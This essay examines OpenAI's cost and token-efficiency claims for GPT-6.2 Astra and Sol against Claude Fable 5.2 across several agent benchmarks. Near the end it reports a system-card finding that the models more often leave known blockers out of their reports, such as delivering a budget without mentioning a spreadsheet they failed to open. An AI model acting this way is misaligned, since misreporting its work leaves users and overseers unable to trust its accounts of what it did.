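A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks it could have included, and a different sample would give somewhat different results. For a pass rate *p* over *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Astra scored 47.5% on 122 tasks, which gives a margin of error of 8.9 points either way. Fable's margin, on 113 tasks, is 9.2 points. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 13 points, far larger than the 0.6-point gap itself.

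The formula assumes that the models took separate tests, so it overstates the uncertainty. They were given mostly the same tasks, and models tend to struggle with the same things. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar results across domains, with both doing well in computational mathematics and poorly in education. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't help determine which is better.

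A task-by-task comparison uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If Astra's and Fable's results were independent, the models would disagree on about 61 of the 122 tasks, and the margin of error on the gap would be about 13 points. If they disagreed on only 20, the margin would be about 7 points. Anyone with both models' results for each task could do this calculation in minutes, but the published averages aren't enough.

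The margin of error for scores depends on how the grades are distributed as well as on their average. Given the implied scores and the published pass rates, the margin of error on the gap would be between 6 and 11 points if the results were independent. The 5.5-point lead is just below the low end of that range. Comparing the results task by task would probably narrow the margin here too, perhaps enough to make the lead clear.

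An agent's score also varies when it repeats the same tasks. Sun and colleagues ran some agents three times. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the standard deviation was 2 or 3 points within each tier, which implies roughly 1.4 points over the whole set. If Astra and Fable vary as much, chance differences between single runs would rarely exceed 4 points. Astra would therefore probably still score higher if somebody repeated the test on the same tasks, but this is less certain for a new set of tasks.

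Each result on version 1.1 seems to come from a single run. All 15 pass rates on Snorkel AI's table for 23 November correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 122, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several runs.

### Harness, effort level and who ran the tests

The card with the two pass rates doesn't list a harness or an effort level. In past entries in Snorkel AI's table, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, with no effort level listed, and Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code at max effort. GPT-6.2 Astra probably also ran in Codex, and Fable 5.2 in Claude Code.

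If so, the test compared two combinations of model and harness. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses, but the effect of the harness can still exceed 5.5 points. On the first version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.5% in Cursor, a coding tool from another company, and 35.8% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, both at high effort. GPT-5.5 got its best score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It is unknown whether Fable 5.2 would also do better in another harness, but the older result is a reason not to credit the whole lead to Astra itself.

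The effort level seems to matter less for the score. In OpenAI's chart for GPT-6.1 Terra, the score rose from 55.9 at low effort to 60.0 at max, with a small dip between medium and high. That 4.1-point range means a mismatch in effort could explain part of a 5.5-point lead but probably not all of it, though it could affect cost far more.

OpenAI seems to have taken Fable's results from the leaderboard rather than running Fable itself, since it calls them "leaderboard results." Astra's result was ready on the day the model was released, so either OpenAI produced it or someone else had early access.

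Developers often run this benchmark themselves, and their figures have so far been close to those on Snorkel AI's table. Google DeepMind reported a pass rate of 39.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 40.2% on the table, and Moonshot reported 43.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 43.4%. Both developers' figures were slightly lower than the table's, so even if OpenAI ran the test on Astra itself, that alone is little reason to distrust the result.

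## Where a twenty-fold cost difference comes from

The simplest way to check the 5% figure is to divide Astra's cost on version 1.1 of the benchmark by Fable's. Newsroom America's report of OpenAI's claim gives the ratio but neither cost. Snorkel AI's table for version 1.1 lists no costs or input tokens for any model, and it still didn't include Astra or Fable on 23 November. If the official leaderboard lists both costs, readers can do the calculation themselves. Input token totals would also help explain why the costs differ.

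The nine tasks missing from Fable's result probably make little difference to the cost ratio. If OpenAI divided Astra's total cost for 122 tasks by Fable's total cost for 113, Astra's cost per task would be 4.6% of Fable's instead of 5%.

Snorkel AI's archived page for the first version is more complete. It lists an estimated cost, a runtime and token totals for almost every run. Two of those runs, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, are a useful precedent.

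### What the older models' bills consisted of

| | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $4,340 | $1,100 |
| Cost per task (152 tasks) | $28.55 | $7.24 |
| Input tokens | 2.7 billion | 580.6 million |
| Output tokens | 10.4 million | 6.3 million |
| Runtime | 70 hours | 146 hours |

Both models had list prices of $10 per million tokens for uncached input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. The nearly fourfold gap therefore came from how many tokens each model used and how many of them were cached.

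Output cost $520 for Fable 5, or 12% of its bill, and $315 for GPT-6 Astra, or 29%. The rest of each bill averages $1.41 per million input tokens for Fable 5 and $1.35 for GPT-6 Astra. Both averages are close to the cached rate, which means that about 95% of Fable 5's input and 96% of GPT-6 Astra's came from the cache.

These averages also show that the cost estimates include the discount for cached input. At the full price of $10, Fable 5's input alone would have cost $27,000. The same calculation for GPT-6 Sol, at its own prices, gives a cached share of 96%, so the estimates appear to be ordinary bills at list prices.

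With those cached shares, the two bills break down as follows.

| Part of the bill | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $1,244 | $227 | $1,017 |
| Cached input | $2,576 | $558 | $2,018 |
| Output | $520 | $315 | $205 |
| **Total** | **$4,340** | **$1,100** | **$3,240** |

Rereading accounts for 62% of the difference, new input for 31% and writing for 6%. The two input rows are approximate because the page rounds Fable 5's input to 2.7 billion tokens, but the error is too small to matter.

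Fable 5 processed about 260 input tokens for every token it wrote, and GPT-6 Astra about 92. Fable 5's runs took less than half as long as GPT-6 Astra's, so longer running time doesn't explain its higher cost. Fable 5 may have taken many short steps, or its prompts may have been longer, for instance because Claude Code kept more files and screenshots in the conversation before summarising it. The token totals fit either explanation.

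The archived figures aren't entirely consistent. Some tasks belong to two difficulty tiers, so the three tiers' costs should add up to at least the total cost of all tasks. GPT-6 Astra's add up to $962, $138 less than its total. An error that size hardly matters for a fourfold gap, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

### Price and usage in "less than a third of the cost"

The split between price and usage is almost the same for GPT-6 Astra's archived tokens as for the worked task. At the new prices, those tokens would cost $657 instead of $1,100, a cut of 40%. To bring the cost down to $367, a third of the original, the new model would also have to use 44% fewer tokens.

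This estimate assumes that GPT-6 Astra used the same mix of tokens on version 1.1 as on the first version, that OpenAI calculated both bills at standard rates, and that GPT-6.2 Astra saved equally on every type of token. Treating all new input as cache writes barely changes the result.

Equal savings are the least realistic of these assumptions, because an agent that finishes in fewer steps saves most on rereading. If uncached input and output fall in proportion to the number of steps and cached input falls in proportion to its square, 36% fewer steps would be enough. Less rereading would not be enough by itself, because the bill would be $434 even with no cached input.

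*深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* (郑, 2026) reports that Astra used 22% fewer tokens than the older model at 20% lower prices, and that the cost of a task fell by almost half. Together, those two reductions would save only 38%. The price of cached input fell further, which could explain the rest. With the archived mix of tokens, the new prices and 22% fewer tokens would save 53%. That is still less than the two thirds OpenAI claims on Agents' Last Exam, so Astra must have cut its token use by more than 22% on that benchmark, unless the older model's bill included surcharges.

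### Whether OpenAI's two ratios fit together

OpenAI's two ratios imply that GPT-6 Astra cost more than 15% as much as Fable 5.2, which would make Fable 5.2 at most about 6.7 times as expensive.

The archived bills compare the costs of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on different sets of tasks. The last column reprices Fable 5's tokens at Fable 5.2's rates, keeping the same share of cached input.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio | Ratio at Fable 5.2's prices |
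|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $4,340 | $1,100 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Linux tasks only | $1,663 | $558 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Near-Term | $1,018 | $283 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Full-Spectrum | $1,826 | $329 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Last-Exam | $2,091 | $350 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

Fable's prices have fallen since the archived results, most of all for cached input. At Fable 5.2's prices, running Fable 5 on all tasks would have cost about $1,930, or 1.8 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio of 6.7 is therefore more unusual than the archived range of 3 to 6 suggests.

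If Fable 5.2 did cost 6.7 times as much as GPT-6 Astra, its bill was nearly four times what Fable 5's tokens would cost at the new prices. The 6.7 is an upper limit, but if "less than a third" meant a quarter, for example, Fable 5.2 would still have cost five times as much as GPT-6 Astra, far above 1.8 times.

The two ratios can both be true only if something made Fable 5.2 much more expensive to run than its price list suggests. Repricing the older models' token use, and assuming Astra uses a further 44% fewer tokens, gives bills of $1,930 for Fable 5.2 and $367 for Astra. Fable's bill is a little over five times Astra's, which leaves a factor of almost four unexplained.

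The ratios also give rough dollar amounts for version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra wrote 5.1 million tokens on it, down from 6.3 million on the first version. If its bill fell in proportion, the version 1.1 run cost about $890. GPT-6.2 Astra would then have cost just under $300, or about $2.40 per task, and Fable 5.2 just under $6,000, or about $50 per task. Sun and colleagues wrote in June that a leading agent cost $3 to $10 per task on average. If the official leaderboard shows bills far from $300 and $6,000, some part of this estimate is wrong.

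Longer output can't explain a bill of $6,000. At $40 per million output tokens, Fable 5.2 would have had to write about 150 million tokens to reach it. The highest total in Snorkel AI's table for version 1.1 is 21.5 million, from Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort, and that much output from Fable 5.2 would cost $860. Artificial Analysis places Fable 5.2 on the frontier for output tokens on the Intelligence Index, but this is little evidence of how much it writes, because the model with the best result is always on the frontier, however many tokens it uses.

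### What the harness changes

Two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran on the first version of the benchmark in several harnesses. OpenClaw, Droid and Cursor work with models from different companies, and ALE-Claw is a simplified harness that the benchmark team built. All the runs in the table were at high effort, except that GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort in Cursor and Snorkel AI lists no effort level for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

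| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Claw | $310 | $1,132 | 3.7 |
| OpenClaw | $447 | $1,689 | 3.8 |
| Droid | $242 | $1,356 | 5.6 |
| Cursor | $174 | $1,899 | 10.9 |
| Developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | $602 | $1,793 | 3.0 |

At high effort, the most expensive harness cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest for GPT-5.5 and 1.7 times as much for Opus 4.7. When both models ran in the same harness at high effort, Opus 4.7 cost 3.7 to 5.6 times as much as GPT-5.5. The choice of model therefore affected the cost more than the choice of harness did, though the model's effect includes its token prices. The gap between the models was smallest when each ran in its developer's own harness, which is probably the setup OpenAI used for its comparison.

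MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, is the only model on the archived page that ran in both Claude Code and Codex. At high effort, it cost $91 in Claude Code and $68 in Codex, and it read 36% more in Claude Code. If the harness affected Fable 5.2 similarly, it would account for only a small part of the missing factor of four. Not every model reads more in Claude Code. Moonshot's Kimi K3 read about a third less there than in Moonshot's own harness.

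A test outside Agents' Last Exam suggests that Fable doesn't always need more tokens than its rivals. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reports that Fable 5 used 37% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, another benchmark for agents. Both models ran in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 in Claude Code read almost five times as much as GPT-5.5 in Codex. The harness and the tasks both differed between the two tests, so either could explain the reversal.

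ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cleaner comparison because it runs one model on the same test in two harnesses. One harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 with the notes, 2.5 times the $19,285 it cost with the preserved reasoning. At max effort, it cost only 1.5 times as much with the notes. A harness can therefore affect cost more than it did for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but none of these comparisons shows a fourfold effect.

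### Reruns and effort levels

Fable's cost has varied a lot between runs. In June 2026, the benchmark reported $15.70 per task for Fable 5 and $3.80 for GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues' totals for the three tiers, $2,402 for Fable 5 and $570 for GPT-5.5, are within ten cents of these figures when divided by 152 tasks. Fable 5 cost more but did not get better results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates of 22.8% for Fable 5, on the tasks it answered itself, and 23.8% for GPT-5.5.

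On the archived page, Fable 5 costs $28.55 per task. Across the three tiers, its token use more than tripled, from 917 million in June to 3.2 billion. Its results also improved, especially on the hardest tasks. Its cost rose from about four times GPT-5.5's to about seven times.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern. Its token use in Claude Code almost quadrupled, from 469 million to 1.8 billion, and its pass rate rose from 15.8% to 27.0%. Opus 4.7's token totals hardly changed. The team probably reran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with different settings, such as a higher effort level or a newer version of Claude Code.

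The extra tokens for Fable 5 could also reflect a change of variant, if Anthropic served a weaker one in June and a stronger one later. Huang (2026), one of the benchmark's core contributors, announced in June that the team had confirmed a "downgrade" of the model. A change of variant wouldn't explain the increase for Opus 4.8.

Token use also jumped between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5, with no effort level listed, used 1.1 billion input tokens and 11.9 million output tokens. Opus 5.5, at max effort, used 4.2 billion and 25.9 million. If Fable 5.2's use grew over Fable 5's in the same proportions, its bill for the first version's tasks would be between $3,900 and $6,700, depending on how much of the extra input was cached. GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated $367 would be between 5.5% and 9.3% of that. OpenAI's 5% is just outside this range, so a similar jump could explain most, and perhaps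 nearly all, of the gap.

Running each model at its highest effort level can exaggerate the cost difference between them. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from a company promoting its own specialised AI systems, includes results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol at several effort levels. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of business operations, Opus 5.5 cost between 2.2 and 2.7 times as much as Sol when both ran at the same level. At the highest level shown for each model (max for Opus 5.5 and xhigh for Sol), Opus 5.5 cost 6.9 times as much. Going from xhigh to max multiplied Opus 5.5's cost by 2.7 and raised its pass rate by 3.1 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance.

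If Fable 5.2 ran at max effort, as Opus 5.5 did in Snorkel AI's tables, a lower effort level might have given nearly the same result at a much lower cost. OpenAI's ratio would still be accurate for the runs it compared, but it would overstate the saving for a customer who uses Fable at that lower level.

However, more effort doesn't always cost more. In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, max was the cheapest of the six effort levels in both harnesses. With the notes harness, the whole test cost $26,098 at max and $49,791 with reasoning turned off. A model that thinks longer before each step may need fewer steps and reread less. Higher effort could have raised or lowered Fable's bill on Agents' Last Exam, and only runs of the same model at several effort levels would show which.

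### Cache misses as an alternative

Poor caching could also have made Fable 5.2 expensive, even if the model did no extra work. The archived runs contain a likely example. At high effort, Opus 4.7 read 1.3 billion tokens in ALE-Claw and 456 million in Claude Code, yet the Claude Code run cost 58% more. Dividing the whole bill by the number of input tokens gives $0.87 per million in ALE-Claw and $3.93 in Claude Code. Output can't explain the difference, because Opus 4.7 wrote less in Claude Code. Either much less of its input was cached in Claude Code, or the cost estimate counted some cached tokens as uncached.

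Cache misses are particularly expensive with Fable 5.2, whose uncached input costs 40 times as much as its cached input, compared with 20 times for GPT-6.2 Astra. If Fable 5.2 used as many tokens as Fable 5 did on the first version, but only 70% of its input came from the cache instead of 95%, its bill would be 3.8 times as high. That would account for the whole missing factor. Such misses are plausible in tasks with long waits because Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes.

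Fable 5.2's input total would help distinguish between these explanations. Fable 5's archived use, scaled down to the 122 tasks of version 1.1, comes to about 2 billion input tokens. If Fable 5.2's total is close to that and its bill is close to $6,000, cache misses are the likely cause, and developers could avoid much of the cost by paying for the one-hour cache. If the total is closer to 8 billion, Fable 5.2 did process about four times that estimate, and developers would need a lower effort level or a harness that shortens the conversation sooner to save money.

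## Whether the new models use fewer tokens

OpenAI claims that both new models deliver better results with fewer output tokens. Testing this requires counting output tokens for an old and a new model on the same tasks, at known effort levels. A smaller bill doesn't prove the claim, because lower prices or less rereading can cut the cost of a job even if the model writes as much as before.

### What OpenAI published

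The most direct evidence comes from GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of long workflows in fields such as consulting, finance and biotechnology. 郑 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on it and wrote 22% fewer output tokens. This comparison is useful because it gives both a score and a token count for the same two models. But it covers only Astra, and we can't tell from a single percentage whether the saving holds at every effort level.

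The gain of 6.2 points may also make the new model look slightly better than it is. In September Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval, and the model scored about 80 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. If GPT-6 Astra was also weak on OpenAI's version, some of the gain only made up for an earlier drop.

Several of OpenAI's other efficiency figures, as Newsroom America reports them, are cost ratios. They are weaker evidence about token use, and how much weaker depends on the two models' prices.

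OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of research work at the command line, at less than a third of the cost. At standard rates, the price cuts alone would have left the cost at 40% or more of GPT-6 Astra's, so the new model must have used fewer tokens of some type. The reduction could have been entirely in input tokens.

On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether changes to real codebases are good enough to merge, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's basic rates are a quarter of Astra's, so if the two models used a similar mix of tokens, Sol used about 20% fewer. This compares two new models, so it doesn't show whether either uses fewer tokens than its predecessor.

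OpenAI also said that Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal evaluation at about a seventh of the cost. Sol's lower prices could explain the whole difference in cost. Its rates are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for uncached input and output and a tenth for cached input. With the mix of tokens from GPT-6 Astra's archived run on Agents' Last Exam, the same number of tokens would cost 15% as much on Sol, which is close to a seventh.

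So the published case for fewer output tokens rests mainly on GDPval v2 for Astra, and it is thinner for Sol.

### Token counts on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis records how many output tokens each model generates across the whole Intelligence Index. The table combines Artificial Analysis' GPT-6 Astra figures with those in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model and effort level | Output tokens | Index score |
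|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 10.3 million | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 18.2 million | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 25.6 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 32.3 million | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 54.3 million | 57 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 275 million | 65 |

The token totals should be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the Korean version of the older model's page, describes version 5.0 of the index, and Fable's page describes version 5.0.1, which has the same nine tests. Fable's total may include some tokens from its fallback model, because Artificial Analysis tested Fable with the default fallback on.

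At max effort, Fable 5.2 wrote five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also processed 28.3 billion input tokens, or 103 for every token it wrote.

Artificial Analysis' launch article describes where GPT-6.2 Astra falls on a chart but doesn't give its token count in the text. The chart shows a frontier like the cost frontier, with output tokens per task in place of cost. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on it, and every other model on the frontier is OpenAI's.

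This is good evidence that OpenAI's models score well for the number of tokens they use, but not that the new models use fewer tokens than the old ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol used roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, yet its low and medium effort levels were on the frontier because its score had also risen. So if GPT-6.2 Sol uses 9% to 23% fewer output tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol, it has only returned to GPT-6 Sol's level.

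A better model can also save tokens without writing less at any setting. At max effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points above GPT-6 Astra. If it gained five points at every effort level and wrote as much as GPT-6 Astra at each, it would score 57 at medium with 18.2 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra needs 54.3 million tokens at max to get the same score. OpenAI could then truthfully advertise the same result with a third of the tokens, but customers would have to switch from max to medium to get that saving. At max, they would get a better result for the same number of tokens.

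OpenAI's sentence can be read either way. Most customers would probably take it to mean that the new model writes less at the setting they already use, but the frontier can't show whether it does.

The saving also depends heavily on the type of work. Artificial Analysis found in September that GPT-6 Astra, at max effort, wrote only about 10% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index. On the company's Coding Agent Index, Astra used about two thirds fewer tokens. The 22% from GDPval v2 is therefore a poor guide to what a programming team would save.

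Fable's five-fold total is similarly limited, because it applies only at max effort. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, wrote 13.1 million output tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max. Its score rose from 58 at low to 66 at max, and was already 65 at xhigh. If Fable 5.2 has the same eleven-fold range in tokens, it writes about 25 million at low effort, roughly as many as GPT-6 Astra writes at high. It would score below 65 at that level, but perhaps not by much.

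### One drawing at three effort levels

Willison's pelican test is a small comparison of old and new models at matching effort levels. The prompt is so short that output tokens account for nearly the whole cost of a drawing, so dividing the cost by the output price gives an approximate token count. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at max effort cost 88.71 cents, which is about 22,180 tokens at $40 per million.

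| Effort level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢, 3,670 tokens | 11.55¢, 2,890 tokens | −21% |
| Xhigh | 33.85¢, 6,770 tokens | 17.70¢, 4,430 tokens | −35% |
| Max | 63.21¢, 12,640 tokens | 88.71¢, 22,180 tokens | +75% |

The new Astra produced far fewer tokens than the old one at the high and xhigh settings, but three quarters more at max. Comparing only costs would make the savings look larger and the increase look smaller, because the new model's price per token is lower. At max, the cost rose by only 40%.

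The two Sol models have the same output price, so their costs and token counts change by the same percentage.

| Effort level | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.66¢, 3,660 tokens | 2.41¢, 2,410 tokens | −34% |
| Xhigh | 5.39¢, 5,390 tokens | 6.74¢, 6,740 tokens | +25% |
| Max | 13.48¢, 13,480 tokens | 13.69¢, 13,690 tokens | +2% |

High is the only level at which both new models wrote less than their predecessors.

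One drawing per setting is very little data, since a model drawing the same thing twice will rarely use the same number of tokens. If we assume that repeated drawings at one setting have a standard deviation of 30%, the ratio between two single drawings would have a standard deviation of about 40%, and every difference in both tables could be chance. With twenty drawings per setting, the uncertainty in the ratio would fall to about 10%, small enough to confirm a change of 35% or 75%.

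Drawing a pelican is also not a demanding task in OpenAI's sense. Some of the extra tokens at max effort went into the picture itself, as Willison describes layered feathers and a trailing red scarf, which take more code to draw. The example shows that a comparison is incomplete without an effort level. It also shows that the new Astra doesn't always write less, though not how often it writes more.

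The jump from xhigh to max needs a proper test. On the drawing, GPT-6.2 Astra produced five times as much output at max as at xhigh, whereas GPT-6 Astra produced 1.9 times as much. The older model's ratio on the Intelligence Index was 1.7, so its ratio on the drawing seems fairly typical. OpenAI may have changed how much reasoning "max" allows. If so, anyone who upgrades and keeps the setting at max could get longer output and a larger bill.

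### Evidence from developers' own tasks

micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) makes a larger comparison. The author runs Agent Duel, which gives pairs of models the same real job in a harness called OpenCode and ranks them by votes. For each model, the post compares the median number of tokens it used with the median for its opponents on the same completed tasks.

Both new models produced fewer tokens relative to their opponents than their predecessors did, and the drop was clearer in reasoning tokens than in total output.

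| | Output tokens, p-value | Reasoning tokens, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.022 | 0.0064 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.0055 | 0.00013 |

Astra's drop in output tokens has a p-value of 0.022, which means that a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. Running four tests makes a false positive more likely, so a common correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Astra's drop in output misses that threshold, and the other three results pass. These results overlap because reasoning tokens are part of output. The p-values also don't measure the size of the drop.

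My main doubt about this design is that a model's ratio also falls when its opponents write more. If a model writes 10,000 tokens against an opponent's 12,500, and a month later writes 10,000 against another opponent's 20,000, its ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.5 even though its own output hasn't changed. Fable 5.2, which writes a great deal at max, came out only eight days before the new OpenAI models, so their opponents may well have been wordier than GPT-6 Astra's. Comparing old and new models against the same opponents would remove the problem.

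Even so, these results are the best independent evidence that the new models write less. They come from real work, they cover Sol as well as Astra, and they agree with OpenAI's figure from GDPval v2. They don't necessarily conflict with the pelican result at the max setting, because people may run most of their work at lower settings.

micjm goes further and calls the new models "underthinking outliers", tuned to save money. The token counts support "outliers". "Underthinking" would require evidence that the models do worse because they reason less, and the Intelligence Index points the other way, with gains of five points for Astra and two for Sol. Coding results are less favourable.

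### Whether shorter answers leave things out

Artificial Analysis ran its Coding Agent Index in Codex at max effort. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol's score fell mainly because of a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which tests how well a model answers questions about a codebase. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to omit key facts.

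Either excessive brevity or a less thorough search of the code would produce this kind of failure. If Sol found the facts but left them out, asking for a fuller answer should recover them with a few hundred more tokens. If Sol never looked in the right file, it needs more steps or a higher effort level. Asking follow-up questions and grading the answers again would distinguish the two explanations.

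OpenAI found a related problem in its own safety tests, and there the model did have the missing information. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker is something that prevents an agent from finishing a job as asked. For example, an agent might fail to open one of five spreadsheets, build a budget from the other four and hand it over without mentioning the fifth.

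According to the card's summary, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI found the increase in two tests and says that added instructions in Codex reduce the omissions.

That remedy depends on the harness, so a developer who runs Astra in other software may have to write similar instructions and check that they work. If instructions are enough, the models evidently can report blockers but don't do so reliably by default. A 100-token warning costs 0.4 cents with Astra, so leaving it out to shorten the final report saves almost nothing compared with what a hidden gap in a budget could cost.

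This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI's push for shorter output caused the omissions. A model can write a long report and still omit a failure, and OpenAI could have shortened the reasoning without changing the final report. But both problems would make token counts overstate the models' efficiency.

Early users also complained that the model's messages left out context. Willison quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who asked a pre-release version to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, the model had stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer should write to. Browne couldn't answer because the question, though short, included none of the context he needed.

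With 22% fewer output tokens per job, the new model saves no tokens overall if omissions force the customer to rerun an extra 28% of jobs in full. This doesn't count the time a person spends noticing that something is missing.

### Why tokens are an uneven unit

Comparisons between companies have a further problem, because each company splits text with its own program, called a tokenizer.

Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text. After many thousands of rounds, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. The result depends on the sample and on when the developer stops, so one tokenizer might split "overcharged" into "over" and "charged", and another into "over", "char" and "ged". Differences can be larger for program code,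 long numbers or languages that were rare in the sample.

Suppose two models write the same 1,000-word memo, but one company's tokenizer splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,690. The second model would appear to have written 30% more.

Anthropic's 30% figure compares only its own models, but it gives a sense of scale. If Fable needed 30% more tokens than GPT-6 Astra for the same text, its 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index would equal about 212 million of OpenAI's, still 3.9 times GPT-6 Astra's total. To explain the whole gap, Fable's tokenizer would have to produce five times as many tokens as OpenAI's from the same text, which isn't plausible.

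If two companies' models are within 20% or 30% of each other in output tokens, counting both with the same tokenizer could reverse their order. Comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra avoid this problem if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer. It probably did, since the models were released less than three months apart, though developers can switch tokenizers between generations, as Anthropic did.

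Token counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. Fable 5.2 wrote five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra at max but took only 2.3 times as long per task on the Intelligence Index, 44.1 minutes compared with 19.2.

Outsiders can compare the length of visible answers by counting words or characters, or by running both answers through the same tokenizer. They usually can't do this for reasoning, because AI companies usually show customers a summary instead of the full text. Outsiders then have to rely on the number of reasoning tokens on the bill, counted in whatever units the company uses.

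## What other tests find about cost

OpenAI's launch figures include one other cost comparison between Astra and Fable 5.2, in which Astra's cost advantage is smaller. Newsroom America reports that on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, Astra cost 17% as much as Fable and had more than twice Fable's pass rate.

The rest of OpenAI's cost ratios don't involve Fable. OpenAI compared its new models with GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science and LifeVal, and compared Sol with the new Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. These figures can help a customer choose among OpenAI's models, but they aren't evidence about Anthropic's models.

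Some of the differences in results are also small. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so Sol's half-point deficit equals less than one task. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks, so Astra's gain of 9 percentage points equals about six. Astra also came first on that test in Artificial Analysis' own runs, which supports OpenAI's claim of a new high.

### The legal test

If OpenAI's ratios are costs per task, the gap between 5% and 17% narrows when we compare cost per success. On the legal test, Astra would have cost a sixth as much per task as Fable while completing more than twice as many tasks, so its cost per success would be less than a twelfth of Fable's, or about 8%. On Agents' Last Exam, the two pass rates are nearly equal, so the ratio would stay at about 5%.

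How much that matters depends on the pass rates themselves. If Fable completed 5% of the assignments and Astra 11%, a law firm would still have to finish or redo most of the work with either model. If Fable completed 40% and Astra 85%, the firm could hand over much more of it.

A fallback model probably affected few of the results in the legal comparison, which is an advantage over Agents' Last Exam. Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, so drafting a contract is unlikely to trigger them.

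Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, also ran its own evaluations. Its head of applied research, Niko Grupen, said GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra with 34.5% fewer output tokens. That is a larger reduction than the 22% OpenAI found on GDPval v2. The statement appeared in OpenAI's launch material, so it isn't fully independent.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

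Artificial Analysis runs the same nine tests on every model in its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists each test's number of tasks and weight in the index.

| Test | Work | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects that end in finished files | 91 | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research at the command line | 70 | 15% |
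| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Other command-line jobs | 66 | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult knowledge and reasoning questions | 1,000 | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDFs | 100 | 5% |

For each test, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of the model's input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the nine results using the weights in the table.

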